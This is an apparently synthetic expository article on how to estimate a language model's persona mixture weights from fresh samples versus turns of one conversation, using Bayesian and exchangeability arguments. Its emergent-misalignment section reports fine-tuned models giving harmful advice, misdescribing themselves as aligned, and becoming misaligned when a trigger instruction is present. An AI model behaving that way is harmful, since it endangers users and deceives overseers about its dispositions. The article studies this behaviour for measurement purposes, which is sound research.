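# Fresh Samples versus One Conversation as Evidence about a Language Model's Personas

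## Persona mixtures and two ways of sampling a model

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write anything longer, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This procedure is called autoregressive sampling. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes such a model as a conditional distribution, P(next token | context), where the context is everything written so far.

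A chat works in much the same way. The software joins an opening prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into a script, which the model continues. Each reply is a *turn*. A *conversation* is one growing script in which the model generates each reply from all the text before it.

Almost nothing else survives from one turn to the next. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines the places in a chat system where a private decision could be stored. The network's parameters are the same for every user and stay fixed during use. The cache that speeds up generation holds only quantities computed from the tokens already present. Chance enters only through the token that the sampler emits, so a "choice" that the model has not written down is not stored anywhere. However, some newer interfaces keep a model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn,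 and some products carry notes about the user from chat to chat. With the notes switched off, all new sessions that hold only the opening prompt start from the same state. Such a session is a *fresh context*.

### Why a mixture of personas

In pre-training, the first phase of its training, a language model learns to predict text by many people and invented characters. Predicting well requires some grasp of who is writing or speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a man must decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model must represent his motives in some way. A *persona* is a character or pattern of behaviour that a language model can produce, and in calculations it is a probability distribution over replies.

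The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed, builds on this. Pre-training leaves a model with a distribution over personas. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw predictor into an assistant, then shifts this distribution much as evidence shifts a person's credences. Each training example raises the weight of the characters who would have given that reply and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, now over versions of one character, the Assistant. Chance and the text of the conversation both affect which version a user meets. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is original, and they credit several earlier writers, including Shanahan's group.

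In symbols, suppose there are $K$ personas, and write $P_k(x \mid c)$ for the probability that persona $k$ gives reply $x$ in context $c$. The model's own probability for the reply is then a weighted average:

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(c)\, P_k(x \mid c).$$

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same formula with an integral over the speaker's hidden state (emotions, beliefs, goals) in place of the sum. The *mixture weights* are the values of $\pi_k$ at the start of a context, for a given opening prompt. As text accumulates, the weights change by Bayes' rule, so the new weight of persona $k$ is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the observed reply. If two personas start with weights of 1/2 each and the reply is ten times as likely under the first, the first persona's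 weight rises to 10/11. The *in-context posterior* is the set of weights implied by the model's predictions after some text.

The formula is exact for one artificial class of models. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, consider transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on sequences generated by drawing a hidden task at random and then drawing a sequence from that task. An ideally trained network of this kind predicts exactly as a Bayesian mixture over tasks would. For networks trained in practice, the description is a good approximation in synthetic settings such as linear regression from examples in the context, but commercial chatbots are not trained on such clean data.

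Researchers disagree about how well this description fits the assistants that people use. Kang and colleagues argue that it fits raw pre-trained models but not instruction-tuned ones, which respond to cues in every turn and speak in one trained voice, and so no longer have a simple description as mixtures of human speakers. Marks and colleagues think that a mixture survives tuning. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first mixture is of human speakers and the second is of versions of a single Assistant. A model with one constant voice is also a mixture, with nearly all its weight on one component. Sensitivity to cues is a more serious concern, because the formula stops being useful if a tuned model reacts to wording in ways that no fixed set of personas would predict. Only experiments can settle whether this happens, and Marks and colleagues leave open how complete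 their account is.

### The game of twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrated the idea with a guessing game. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess the object through yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a quite different object that fits the answers just as well. This could not happen if the chatbot had picked an object at the start. Each answer only narrowed the set of objects it might name at the end. In their analogy, the opening prompt likewise leaves many characters possible, and the conversation rules some of them out.

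Later tests also found that models fail to commit to a choice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects, then asked for the choice after every turn in a separate copy of the dialogue. The answer changed at least once in 94 to 100 per cent of dialogues, depending on the model and the task, even though they had turned off random sampling for most models. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode, with the assistant as the host, who picks a five-digit number and scores each guess by how many digits are right. The assistant said every time that it had picked a number, but by the seventh turn of every game, no number fit all its scores. In one game, 73685 was the only number that fit the scores so far, but when the experimenters guessed it, the assistant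 marked it as only partly right. So a real system may fail both to commit to a choice and to keep track of what its own answers have ruled out, whereas a well-behaved mixture fails only to commit.

One might conclude that it makes no sense to speak of *the* persona of a conversation, if nothing fixes a persona at the start. For an ideal mixture it does make sense, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Assume that each persona's replies ignore the earlier replies, and write $\pi_k$ for the starting weights. The model gives the first reply $x_1$ the probability $\sum_k \pi_k P_k(x_1)$. It then updates its weights and gives the second reply the probability

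$$P(x_2 \mid x_1) = \frac{\sum_k \pi_k P_k(x_1) P_k(x_2)}{\sum_k \pi_k P_k(x_1)}.$$

Multiplying the probability of the first reply by the probability of the second given the first cancels the denominator and leaves $\sum_k \pi_k P_k(x_1) P_k(x_2)$. This is the probability of the two replies if one persona were drawn at the start, with chances $\pi_k$, and wrote both. The same argument works for any number of turns, so a model that commits to a persona at the start and one that never commits produce the same transcripts with the same frequencies.

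Kocakir and Ugurdag checked the equivalent claim for their game by simulation. One host fixed a secret number in advance. The other fixed no number and scored each guess against one chosen at random from those still compatible with the earlier scores. Guessers needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. Someone who sees only transcripts can therefore treat a conversation's persona as though the model had drawn it before the first reply, without introducing errors into their predictions.

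The same result is a reason not to treat the mixture as a description of the model's internal structure. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no stance on whether a model represents its characters explicitly. Fortini (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, notes that the artificial class of models described above approximates a Bayesian reasoner's predictions without ever explicitly representing a posterior. Where researchers do find something like persona weights inside a network, the weights need not belong to separate components. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), each persona corresponds to a direction in one shared internal state, and the in-context posterior corresponds to graded coefficients along those directions. After a long run of statements by one persona,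 the coefficient on that persona's direction averaged 0.96 across three personas. No one has published a pre-trained model's starting persona weights to compare with such measurements, so anyone who wants them has to estimate them, most simply by sampling from the model.

### Two sampling schemes

Suppose someone has a fixed opening prompt and a budget of replies to collect.

One way to sample a model is to open $n$ fresh contexts and take a single turn from each. Each context starts from the same prompt and parameters, and no text passes between them.

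The other way is to open one conversation and take $m$ turns from it. The person repeats the same request at each turn to keep the turns comparable. The model generates the first reply from the prompt alone and each later reply from the prompt and all earlier exchanges.

In general, we sample a model in $n$ conversations of $m$ turns each, which gives $nm$ replies. Twenty replies may come from twenty conversations or from one, and the two tallies can look identical. We need three concepts from probability to work out what each tally is evidence for.

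### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Random quantities are *independent* if their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. They are *conditionally independent* given another quantity if they are independent once that quantity is known. They are *exchangeable* if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability.

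Coin tosses can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Someone picks one with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly without revealing which it is. The tosses are independent given the coin, but dependent for anyone who doesn't know which coin it is. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, but two heads in a row have probability (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, where independence would require 0.25. After one head, the probability of another rises to 0.68, because the head is evidence about which coin was picked. The tosses are still exchangeable because the order of the results doesn't affect their probability: heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads all have probability 0.08.

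The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, states the result for sequences of zeros and ones. If $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ is an infinite exchangeable sequence of this kind, there is a probability distribution $\mu$ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every $N$ and every choice of values,

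$$P(X_1 = x_1, \ldots, X_N = x_N) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} p^{x_i}(1-p)^{1-x_i} \, d\mu(p).$$

The sequence behaves as if someone drew a coin with bias $p$ from $\mu$ and then used that coin for every toss. For the pair of coins above, $\mu$ puts half its weight on 0.8 and half on 0.2. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) gives a version of the theorem that also covers outcomes other than zeros and ones. In this version, a distribution $F$ over possible outcomes replaces the bias $p$, and with probability one the observed frequencies converge to the $F$ that was drawn. In the long run, the two-coin sequence will therefore have near 80 per cent heads or near 20 per cent, and never near 50, although each single toss has an even chance of heads.

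The theorem requires an infinite sequence because a finite exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of coins. For example, if two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds one white and one black, white-black and black-white are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of coins could produce them, since any mixture that sometimes gives each colour also sometimes gives the same colour twice. Conversations are finite, so applying the theorem to them assumes that the exchangeable pattern would continue however long they ran.

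### The observer's mixture and the model's mixture

The theorem applies in two places here. They are easy to confuse because each gives a mixture, and the same replies change both mixtures.

The first place is the mind of an *observer*, an outside person who is unsure of the model's mixture weights. Fortini and Petrone explain this use with an urn of unknown composition. An observer who thinks the order of the draws is uninformative will treat them as exchangeable, and by the theorem will reason as if someone had first drawn the composition from a prior distribution. The composition is actually fixed but unknown to the observer, and the exchangeability expresses the observer's information, whatever the physical mechanism. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) equates assuming exchangeable data with assuming independent draws from an unknown distribution, with a prior over what that distribution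 might be. For a fixed prompt, a model's mixture weights are like the urn's composition, and they are the unknown in the observer's mixture. The observer's credence about them after seeing samples is the *observer's posterior*.

The second place is inside the model's own predictions. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, applied the theorem there. If a model's predictions treat a sequence as exchangeable, then

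$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\, d\theta,$$

and the model acts as though it were inferring a hidden source $\theta$ from the text so far. Their $\theta$ was the mix of topics in a document. They trained a small transformer on artificial documents in which word order carried no information, and a simple linear readout of its internal state then identified the leading topic 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on how evenly the topics were mixed. Natural text is not exchangeable, as Zhang and colleagues concede; their defence is that topic depends little on word order. Anyone who puts "persona" in place of "topic" needs a similar defence, and real conversations strain it. In the model's mixture, then, the unknown is which persona is producing the present conversation. Chance settles that afresh every time, with the mixture weights as the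 odds.

Both mixtures fit in one line. Let $x_{ij}$ be turn $j$ of conversation $i$, let $\Lambda$ be the observer's credence about the weights $\pi = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_K)$ before any sampling, and suppose that the observer knows how each persona replies. The observer's probability for the whole collection is

$$P(\text{all replies}) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} P_k(x_{ij}) \right] d\Lambda(\pi).$$

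The outer integral is the observer's mixture. It is outside the product over conversations because the same set of weights applies to every conversation. The sum in square brackets is the model's mixture, and it occurs once per conversation because each conversation has its own persona.

One way to keep them apart is to imagine an observer who knows the weights exactly. The outer integral then drops out, and replies from separate fresh contexts become independent, so one reply does not help predict another. The turns of a single conversation remain dependent, because the early turns are evidence about which persona will write the later ones.

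### The running example

The smallest model that shows all this has two personas and two possible replies, A and B. The *steady* persona always answers A. The *variable* persona answers A or B with equal chance, each time without regard to its earlier answers. The opening prompt gives the variable persona weight $w$ and the steady persona weight $1 - w$:

| Persona | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B |
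|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $1 - w$ | 1 | 0 |
| Variable | $w$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Unless stated otherwise, $w = 1/2$. The user makes the same request at every turn, and the persona does not change within a conversation.

An observer who knows the table's last two columns may still not know the value of $w$, which is the same for every conversation with this model and prompt, or which persona the current conversation has. The example is deliberately asymmetric, since the variable persona can produce any string of replies that the steady one can, but not vice versa. The Waluigi argument about well-behaved characters that give way to their opposites has the same asymmetry.

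## What draws from fresh contexts estimate

Suppose an observer opens 1,000 fresh contexts with the same prompt and takes one reply from each. The model computes the same probabilities for the reply in every context, and the sampler makes a new random choice each time. The replies are therefore independent draws from a single distribution, or *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.).

Commercial interfaces let developers draw from fresh contexts. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so a developer who leaves out the earlier messages gets a fresh context. Statistical independence also requires new random choices. A program that restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time may collect the same reply 1,000 times.

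Social scientists who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents also need independent draws. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, recommends them and warns against putting a model's earlier outputs back into the prompt. Madden adds that the replies are draws from a model, not from a human population. In earlier experiments, models' answers clustered more tightly than people's, so a large sample can give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Persona weights are a property of the model itself, so draws from the model are the right data for estimating them.

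### Independent draws, exchangeable predictions

For an observer who doesn't know the mixture weights, the replies are exchangeable but not independent. Fortini and Petrone point out that an observer who treated them as independent would make the same prediction for the next reply whatever the earlier ones were, and so would learn nothing from them.

In the running example, the variable persona has weight $w$ and answers B half the time, so a fresh reply is B with probability $w/2$. Suppose the observer has a uniform prior, which treats every value of $w$ from 0 to 1 as equally credible. The average of $w$ is 1/2, so the predicted chance of B is 1/4. If the first reply is B, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by $w/2$. The average of $w$ rises to 2/3, and the predicted chance of B in the next fresh context rises to 1/3. If the first reply is A, the multiplier is $1 - w/2$, the average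 of $w$ falls to 4/9, and the predicted chance of B falls to 2/9. The first reply changes the observer's prediction but not the model's probabilities in the second context.

After $n$ fresh turns with $b$ B answers, the observer's posterior is

$$p(w \mid b, n) \propto p(w) \left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^{b} \left(1 - \frac{w}{2}\right)^{n-b}.$$

Only the two counts enter the formula, so the observer can throw away the order of the replies.

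*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of how language models reason within a limited number of tokens, uses this structure to predict success over repeated attempts. It assumes that each question has its own success probability and that, given this probability, repeated answers to the question are independent.

### An average over personas

The fraction of $n$ fresh contexts that produce a given reply $x$ estimates the weighted average $P(x) = \sum_k \pi_k P_k(x)$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{P(x)(1 - P(x))/n}$. Fresh single turns thus estimate the *average reply distribution* over all possible replies. Two mixtures with the same average distribution produce statistically identical samples of single turns, however many the observer draws.

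When $w = 1/2$, the model in the running example answers B a quarter of the time. A model with only one persona that answers B with probability 1/4 at every turn does the same, so no number of fresh single turns can distinguish the two models.

Even when the observer knows how each persona behaves, the model may give too few kinds of reply to determine the weights. Suppose the model might also have a contrary persona that always answers B. If 25 per cent of replies are B, the weights could be 1/2 steady and 1/2 variable, 3/4 steady and 1/4 contrary, or one of many blends of these. Two possible replies give only one independent frequency, which can determine only one unknown weight.

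In general, each possible reply gives one linear equation in the weights $\pi_k$. The equations have a unique solution if no persona's reply distribution $P_k$ is a linear combination of the others'. With a finite sample, the observer can estimate the weights by maximising the log-likelihood, $\sum_i \log \sum_k \pi_k P_k(x_i)$. This function is concave in the weights, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Real replies are long texts, so there are many possible replies and therefore many equations. Knowing $P_k$ is harder, and recovering personas whose behaviour is unknown generally takes several turns from each conversation.

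### The weight of a known persona

Suppose 1,000 fresh turns produce 250 B answers, and the observer knows how the steady and variable personas behave. The share of B is 0.25, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/1000} = 0.0137$. Since B has probability $w/2$, the observer doubles both numbers to estimate $w$ as 0.50, with a standard error of 0.027 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.45 to 0.55. A uniform prior gives nearly the same answer, because 1,000 replies outweigh it.

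Part of this error comes from not seeing which persona wrote each reply. Only the variable persona can produce a B, but either persona can produce an A. With $w = 1/2$, one A in three comes from the variable persona. If each reply were labelled with its persona, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1000} = 0.016$. The variance without labels is three times as large, so 1,000 unlabelled replies give about as much precision as 333 labelled ones. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 without labels would take 7,500 fresh contexts.

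### When a reply never appears

Suppose instead that the observer takes 200 fresh turns and every answer is A. The best-fitting value of $w$ is zero, but small positive values fit almost as well. If $w$ were 1 per cent, the chance of 200 A answers would still be $0.995^{200}$, or 37 per cent.

With a uniform prior on the variable persona's weight $w$, the posterior density is proportional to $(1 - w/2)^{200}$. The posterior probability that $w$ exceeds $u$ is almost exactly $(1 - u/2)^{201}$. This equals 0.05 at $u = 0.0296$, so the 95 per cent upper bound on $w$ is about 3 per cent.

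A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives the same figure. An event with probability $p$ fails to occur in $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the B reply, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. The variable persona answers B half the time, so the bound on its weight is twice that, or 3 per cent. A persona that seldom gives its telltale reply is harder to exclude, because the rule bounds the probability of the reply rather than the weight of the persona. If the variable persona answered B only once in fifty turns, the same 200 A answers would be consistent with a weight of up to 75 per cent.

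The bound also depends on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a uniform prior on $p$ gives a bound of about $3/(n+1)$, but that other priors statisticians call non-informative give much lower bounds. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) find in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that, among the common choices, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule. In the running example, a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior on $w$, which puts extra density near 0 and 1, lowers the bound from 3 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. An observer who began with even odds that the variable persona was absent, and a uniform prior otherwise, would end up 99 per cent sure that it was absent.

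Winkler and colleagues argue that people should report the whole posterior from an honest prior, because a bound that looks cautious can mislead when it is used in a later calculation. Their example is the newborn daughter of one of them, whose test for a rare disorder was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her calculated chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3 per cent using the average of their posterior. Similarly, with a uniform prior, the average of $w$ after 200 A answers is about 1 per cent, so the observer should expect the variable persona about 10 times in the next 1,000 fresh contexts, rather than the 30 implied by the upper bound.

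The rule of three covers one reply that the observer named in advance. An observer who wants to cover every unseen reply needs a wider bound, such as the one in *CITE* (2026), a method for deciding when to stop sampling answers from a language model. In a simple version of the argument, a reply with probability $u$ or more stays unseen through $t$ i.i.d. draws with probability at most $(1-u)^t$, and at most $1/u$ different replies can have a probability that high. The chance that any of them stays unseen is therefore at most $(1-u)^t/u$. With 200 draws, this chance is at most 5 per cent when $u$ is 3.2 per cent, and that value of $u$ is about twice the bound for a single named reply. *CITE* weights the replies by their probabilities so that its bound holds at every sample size at once.

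### What has to stay fixed

Each estimate applies only to one model, one opening prompt and one set of sampling settings, including temperature, which a later section covers. The opening prompt includes the *system prompt*, the instructions that a company places before the user's first message, which users often can't see. Weights estimated through a programming interface with no system prompt may not apply to the same company's chat app. Even if they do, they may stop applying when the company edits the app's system prompt.

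With a memory feature on, the draws are no longer independent, because notes saved from earlier chats carry traces of earlier replies into later contexts.

A change of model version may not show in the totals. Suppose a provider replaces a model with $w = 0.2$ by one with $w = 0.8$ after the first 500 of 1,000 draws. The observer will see about 50 B answers in the first half and 200 in the second. Pooling them gives $w = 0.50$ with a small standard error, although neither model had that weight. Recording the time of every draw is therefore useful, even though the order carries no information if the assumptions hold. An observer who compares several prompts can also run them in random order, so that a change of version doesn't look like a difference between prompts.

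### Emergent misalignment as a test case

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that results from fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming, for example telling users to electrocute themselves. Under Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, this happens because the training examples raise the weight of malicious characters. Researchers usually measure the effect with repeated fresh samples, so it is a good case for examining what we can learn about persona weights from such samples.

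Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They put 168 prompts from outside the training domains to each copy and generated eight replies per prompt, 1,344 in all. Another language model, the judge, scored every reply from 0 to 100. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. They also tested the copies on nine prompts from a separate benchmark, with 16 replies per prompt:

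| Training data | 168 prompts, 8 replies each | 9 prompts, 16 replies each |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26.8% | 38.9% |
| Financial | 34.5% | 50.7% |
| Sports | 27.3% | 41.7% |

For a fixed list of 168 prompts, the standard error of the medical figure is at most 1.2 percentage points. The error is larger for a rate that covers prompts in general, because the prompts are then a sample, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) assumes. The second set of prompts changed the figure by 12 points. Part of the reason may be that every prompt in the benchmark had already produced at least one bad reply from the medical model.

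Saxena (2026) found a much larger effect of the prompt in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*. Saxena fine-tuned three models on harmful medical advice, and every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the response between start and end tags. The test used eight open-ended questions with 50 replies each, and a reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. With the instruction, the three models gave misaligned replies at rates of 22.8, 13.0 and 12.2 per cent. Without it, the rates were 0.0, 0.2 and 1.0 per cent.

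The first model, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave no misaligned replies in 400 draws without the instruction. By the rule of three, its average rate on those eight questions was at most 0.75 per cent. That bound is sound for prompts without the instruction, but adding that one sentence raised the rate at least thirtyfold. Draws from fresh contexts that all lack the trigger can't show how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

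### Why a 27 per cent rate is not a 27 per cent weight

It is tempting to read the medical model's 26.8 per cent as the weight of a bad persona. Suppose for simplicity that all the replies come from one prompt and two personas. The bad persona has weight $v$ and gives bad replies with probability $b$, and the other gives them with probability $a$. The overall rate is then $r = vb + (1-v)a$, so

$$v = \frac{r - a}{b - a}.$$

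A rate of 27 per cent is compatible with very different weights:

| Bad replies from bad persona | Bad replies from other persona | Weight of bad persona |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 50% | 0% | 54% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 43% |
| 100% | 20% | 9% |

The rate equals the weight only in the first row, where one persona always gives bad replies and the other never does. When the judge mistakenly marks harmless replies as bad, the apparent value of $a$ rises. In the experiment, each of the 168 prompts can have its own weights and its own values of $a$ and $b$, and the published rate averages over all the prompts.

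*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides evidence that bad personas are not uniformly bad. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions, once and then in ten independent runs. A judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as harmful. For every model, more questions got a harmful reply in at least one of the ten runs than in the single run. So for some questions, the same model gave a harmful reply on some draws and not on others.

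Weckauff and colleagues also showed the models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one they resembled. The three models with medical, financial and sports training chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers call these *coherent-persona* models because their self-descriptions match their harmful behaviour. The other three, called *inverted-persona* models, were trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice. They always chose the aligned description, yet at least one of their ten replies was harmful for 65, 97 and 92 per cent of the questions respectively.

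The inverted models don't fit a mixture of one thoroughly malicious persona and one thoroughly harmless one, with the same weights for every prompt. In such a mixture, the rates of harmful replies and misaligned self-descriptions would both equal the malicious persona's weight. For the security model, 97 per cent over ten runs implies an average rate of at least 30 per cent per reply, but the model was never recorded as choosing the misaligned description. The counting method explains some of this gap, because the researchers took the majority answer of ten runs for each pair of descriptions, which tends to hide a minority persona. However, a persona with 30 per cent weight that always chose the misaligned description would still have won the vote on about 5 per cent of the 150 pairs, or about seven pairs, whereas the actual number was zero.

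The mixture description can accommodate this in two ways. The model may have a persona that gives harmful advice while describing itself as aligned, as some people do. Or the model may weight its personas differently when asked to describe itself than when asked for advice. In either case, there is no single "weight of the bad persona" for the 27 per cent to measure.

Models with the same misalignment rate can also differ in which bad behaviours they show. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They scored each change from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible rate). The usual eight-question misalignment rate correlated well with the average size of the changes (rank correlation 0.84). But of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates,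 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

A rise in the rate after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean that any persona's weight has changed, because training can also alter the personas' own reply distributions. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to play 100 fixed characters and answer each item of a moral questionnaire ten times. After training on insecure code, the stability of a character's repeated answers fell by 75 per cent on average across four model families. Naming the character in the prompt largely fixes the persona, so this looks like a change in the personas rather than in their weights. However, training on secure code also reduced stability by 60 per cent, so most of the loss may come from fine-tuning of any kind.

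## What the turns of one conversation estimate

If the observer collects 200 replies from a single conversation instead of one from each of 200 fresh contexts, each reply depends on all the earlier ones. The evidence the replies provide therefore depends on the probability that the mixture assigns to the conversation as a whole.

### One persona per conversation

The two-turn argument for treating a persona as drawn at the start extends to any number of turns. Write

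$$Z_m = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} P_k(x_j), \qquad Z_0 = 1.$$

After $m$ replies, Bayes' rule gives persona $k$ the in-context weight $\pi_k \prod_{j \le m} P_k(x_j) / Z_m$. The model's probability for the next reply is the average of the personas' probabilities under these weights, and this average equals $Z_{m+1}/Z_m$. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a sequence as the product of each item's probability given the earlier items, so

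$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_m) = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0} \cdot \frac{Z_2}{Z_1} \cdots \frac{Z_m}{Z_{m-1}} = Z_m.$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving $Z_m$, the probability of the conversation if a single persona, drawn with probability $\pi_k$, wrote all of it.

This result also holds when a persona's text depends on what came before. Every step of the proof stays the same if we replace $P_k(x_j)$ with $P_k(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})$, so a persona may tell a story in order or stay angry about an earlier remark. The proof still requires the weights to follow Bayes' rule exactly and the sampler to use the model's probabilities unmodified.

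When the personas ignore earlier text, the share of replies equal to $x$ in a long conversation with persona $k$ approaches $P_k(x)$, by the law of large numbers, and not the weighted average over personas. In the running example with $w = 1/2$, fresh contexts give B a quarter of the time, while a long conversation gives B either never or about half the time. If 500 of 1,000 turns are B, the observer can estimate this persona's rate of B with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but still knows little about how often the model starts conversations with this persona.

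Unlike fresh single turns, one conversation can still distinguish the running example from a model whose only persona answers B with probability 1/4. In 100 turns, the single-persona model would give about 25 B answers, with a standard deviation of about 4, whereas the running example would give none or about 50. But a conversation with 50 B answers looks the same as one from a model that has only the variable persona.

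### How the in-context weights move

In the running example, the steady persona is twice as likely as the variable persona to answer A each time. If the two personas start at even odds, $m$ answers of A therefore reduce the variable persona's in-context weight to $1/(2^m + 1)$. The probability that the next reply is B is half that weight.

| Turns so far, all A | Weight of variable persona | Chance that next reply is B |
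|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 |

The chance that a conversation ever contains a B is 1/2. This is obvious if one imagines the persona drawn at the start, because half of all conversations have the variable persona and it is certain to answer B sooner or later. The turn-by-turn calculation agrees. The chance of no B in the first $m$ turns is

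$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1} \left(1 - \frac{1}{2(2^j+1)}\right) = \frac{2^m + 1}{2^{m+1}},$$

which falls from 3/4 after one turn towards 1/2 and never goes below it.

The weights in any one conversation move towards 0 or 1, but their average over conversations stays constant. At the first turn, the variable persona's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 with probability 3/4 and jumps to 1 with probability 1/4, so its average stays at 1/2. The average also stays constant at every later turn, and for every ideal mixture, which makes each weight a *martingale*. Among a thousand conversations with the same sequence of requests, the average weight of each persona should be about the same at turn 100 as at turn 1. If it rises or falls steadily, the model is not behaving as an ideal mixture.

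### What an observer learns about the weights

Now take the observer who doesn't know $w$ and starts from a uniform prior. If all $m$ turns are A, the likelihood of a given $w$ is

$$(1 - w) + w\,2^{-m}.$$

As the conversation grows, the second term approaches zero and the likelihood approaches $1 - w$. The posterior density is then $2(1-w)$, which has a mean of 1/3. The posterior probability that $w$ exceeds $u$ is $(1-u)^2$, which is about 0.05 at $u = 0.78$. So even after an endless run of A answers, the observer can't exclude a model that starts three-quarters of its conversations with the variable persona.

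If at least one answer is B, the steady persona is impossible, and the likelihood is $w\,2^{-m}$. The factor $2^{-m}$ is the same for every $w$, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized. The posterior density is therefore $2w$, with mean 2/3, however many turns the conversation has.

| Replies | Mean of $w$ | 95% upper bound on $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 turn, A | 0.44 | 0.93 |
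| 5 turns of one conversation, all A | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 200 turns of one conversation, all A | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| One conversation of any length with at least one B | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 200 fresh contexts, all A | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The first five turns provide almost all the information about $w$ that the conversation can give. The next 195 turns lower the upper bound by about two percentage points, while 200 fresh draws lower it to 3 per cent. The likelihood levels off at $1 - w$ because that is the probability of drawing the steady persona once. From one conversation, the observer can learn at most which persona it has, which gives as much information about the weights as one labelled draw.

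With so little evidence, the prior matters a great deal. An observer might start with a 50 per cent probability that the variable persona doesn't exist, and a uniform prior on $w$ if it does. An endless run of A answers in one conversation would raise that probability only to 67 per cent, while 200 fresh draws that all gave A would raise it to 99 per cent. A single conversation is even less informative when there are more personas. With ten personas and a uniform prior over all possible sets of weights, identifying the conversation's persona with certainty raises the estimate of its weight only from 10 to 18 per cent.

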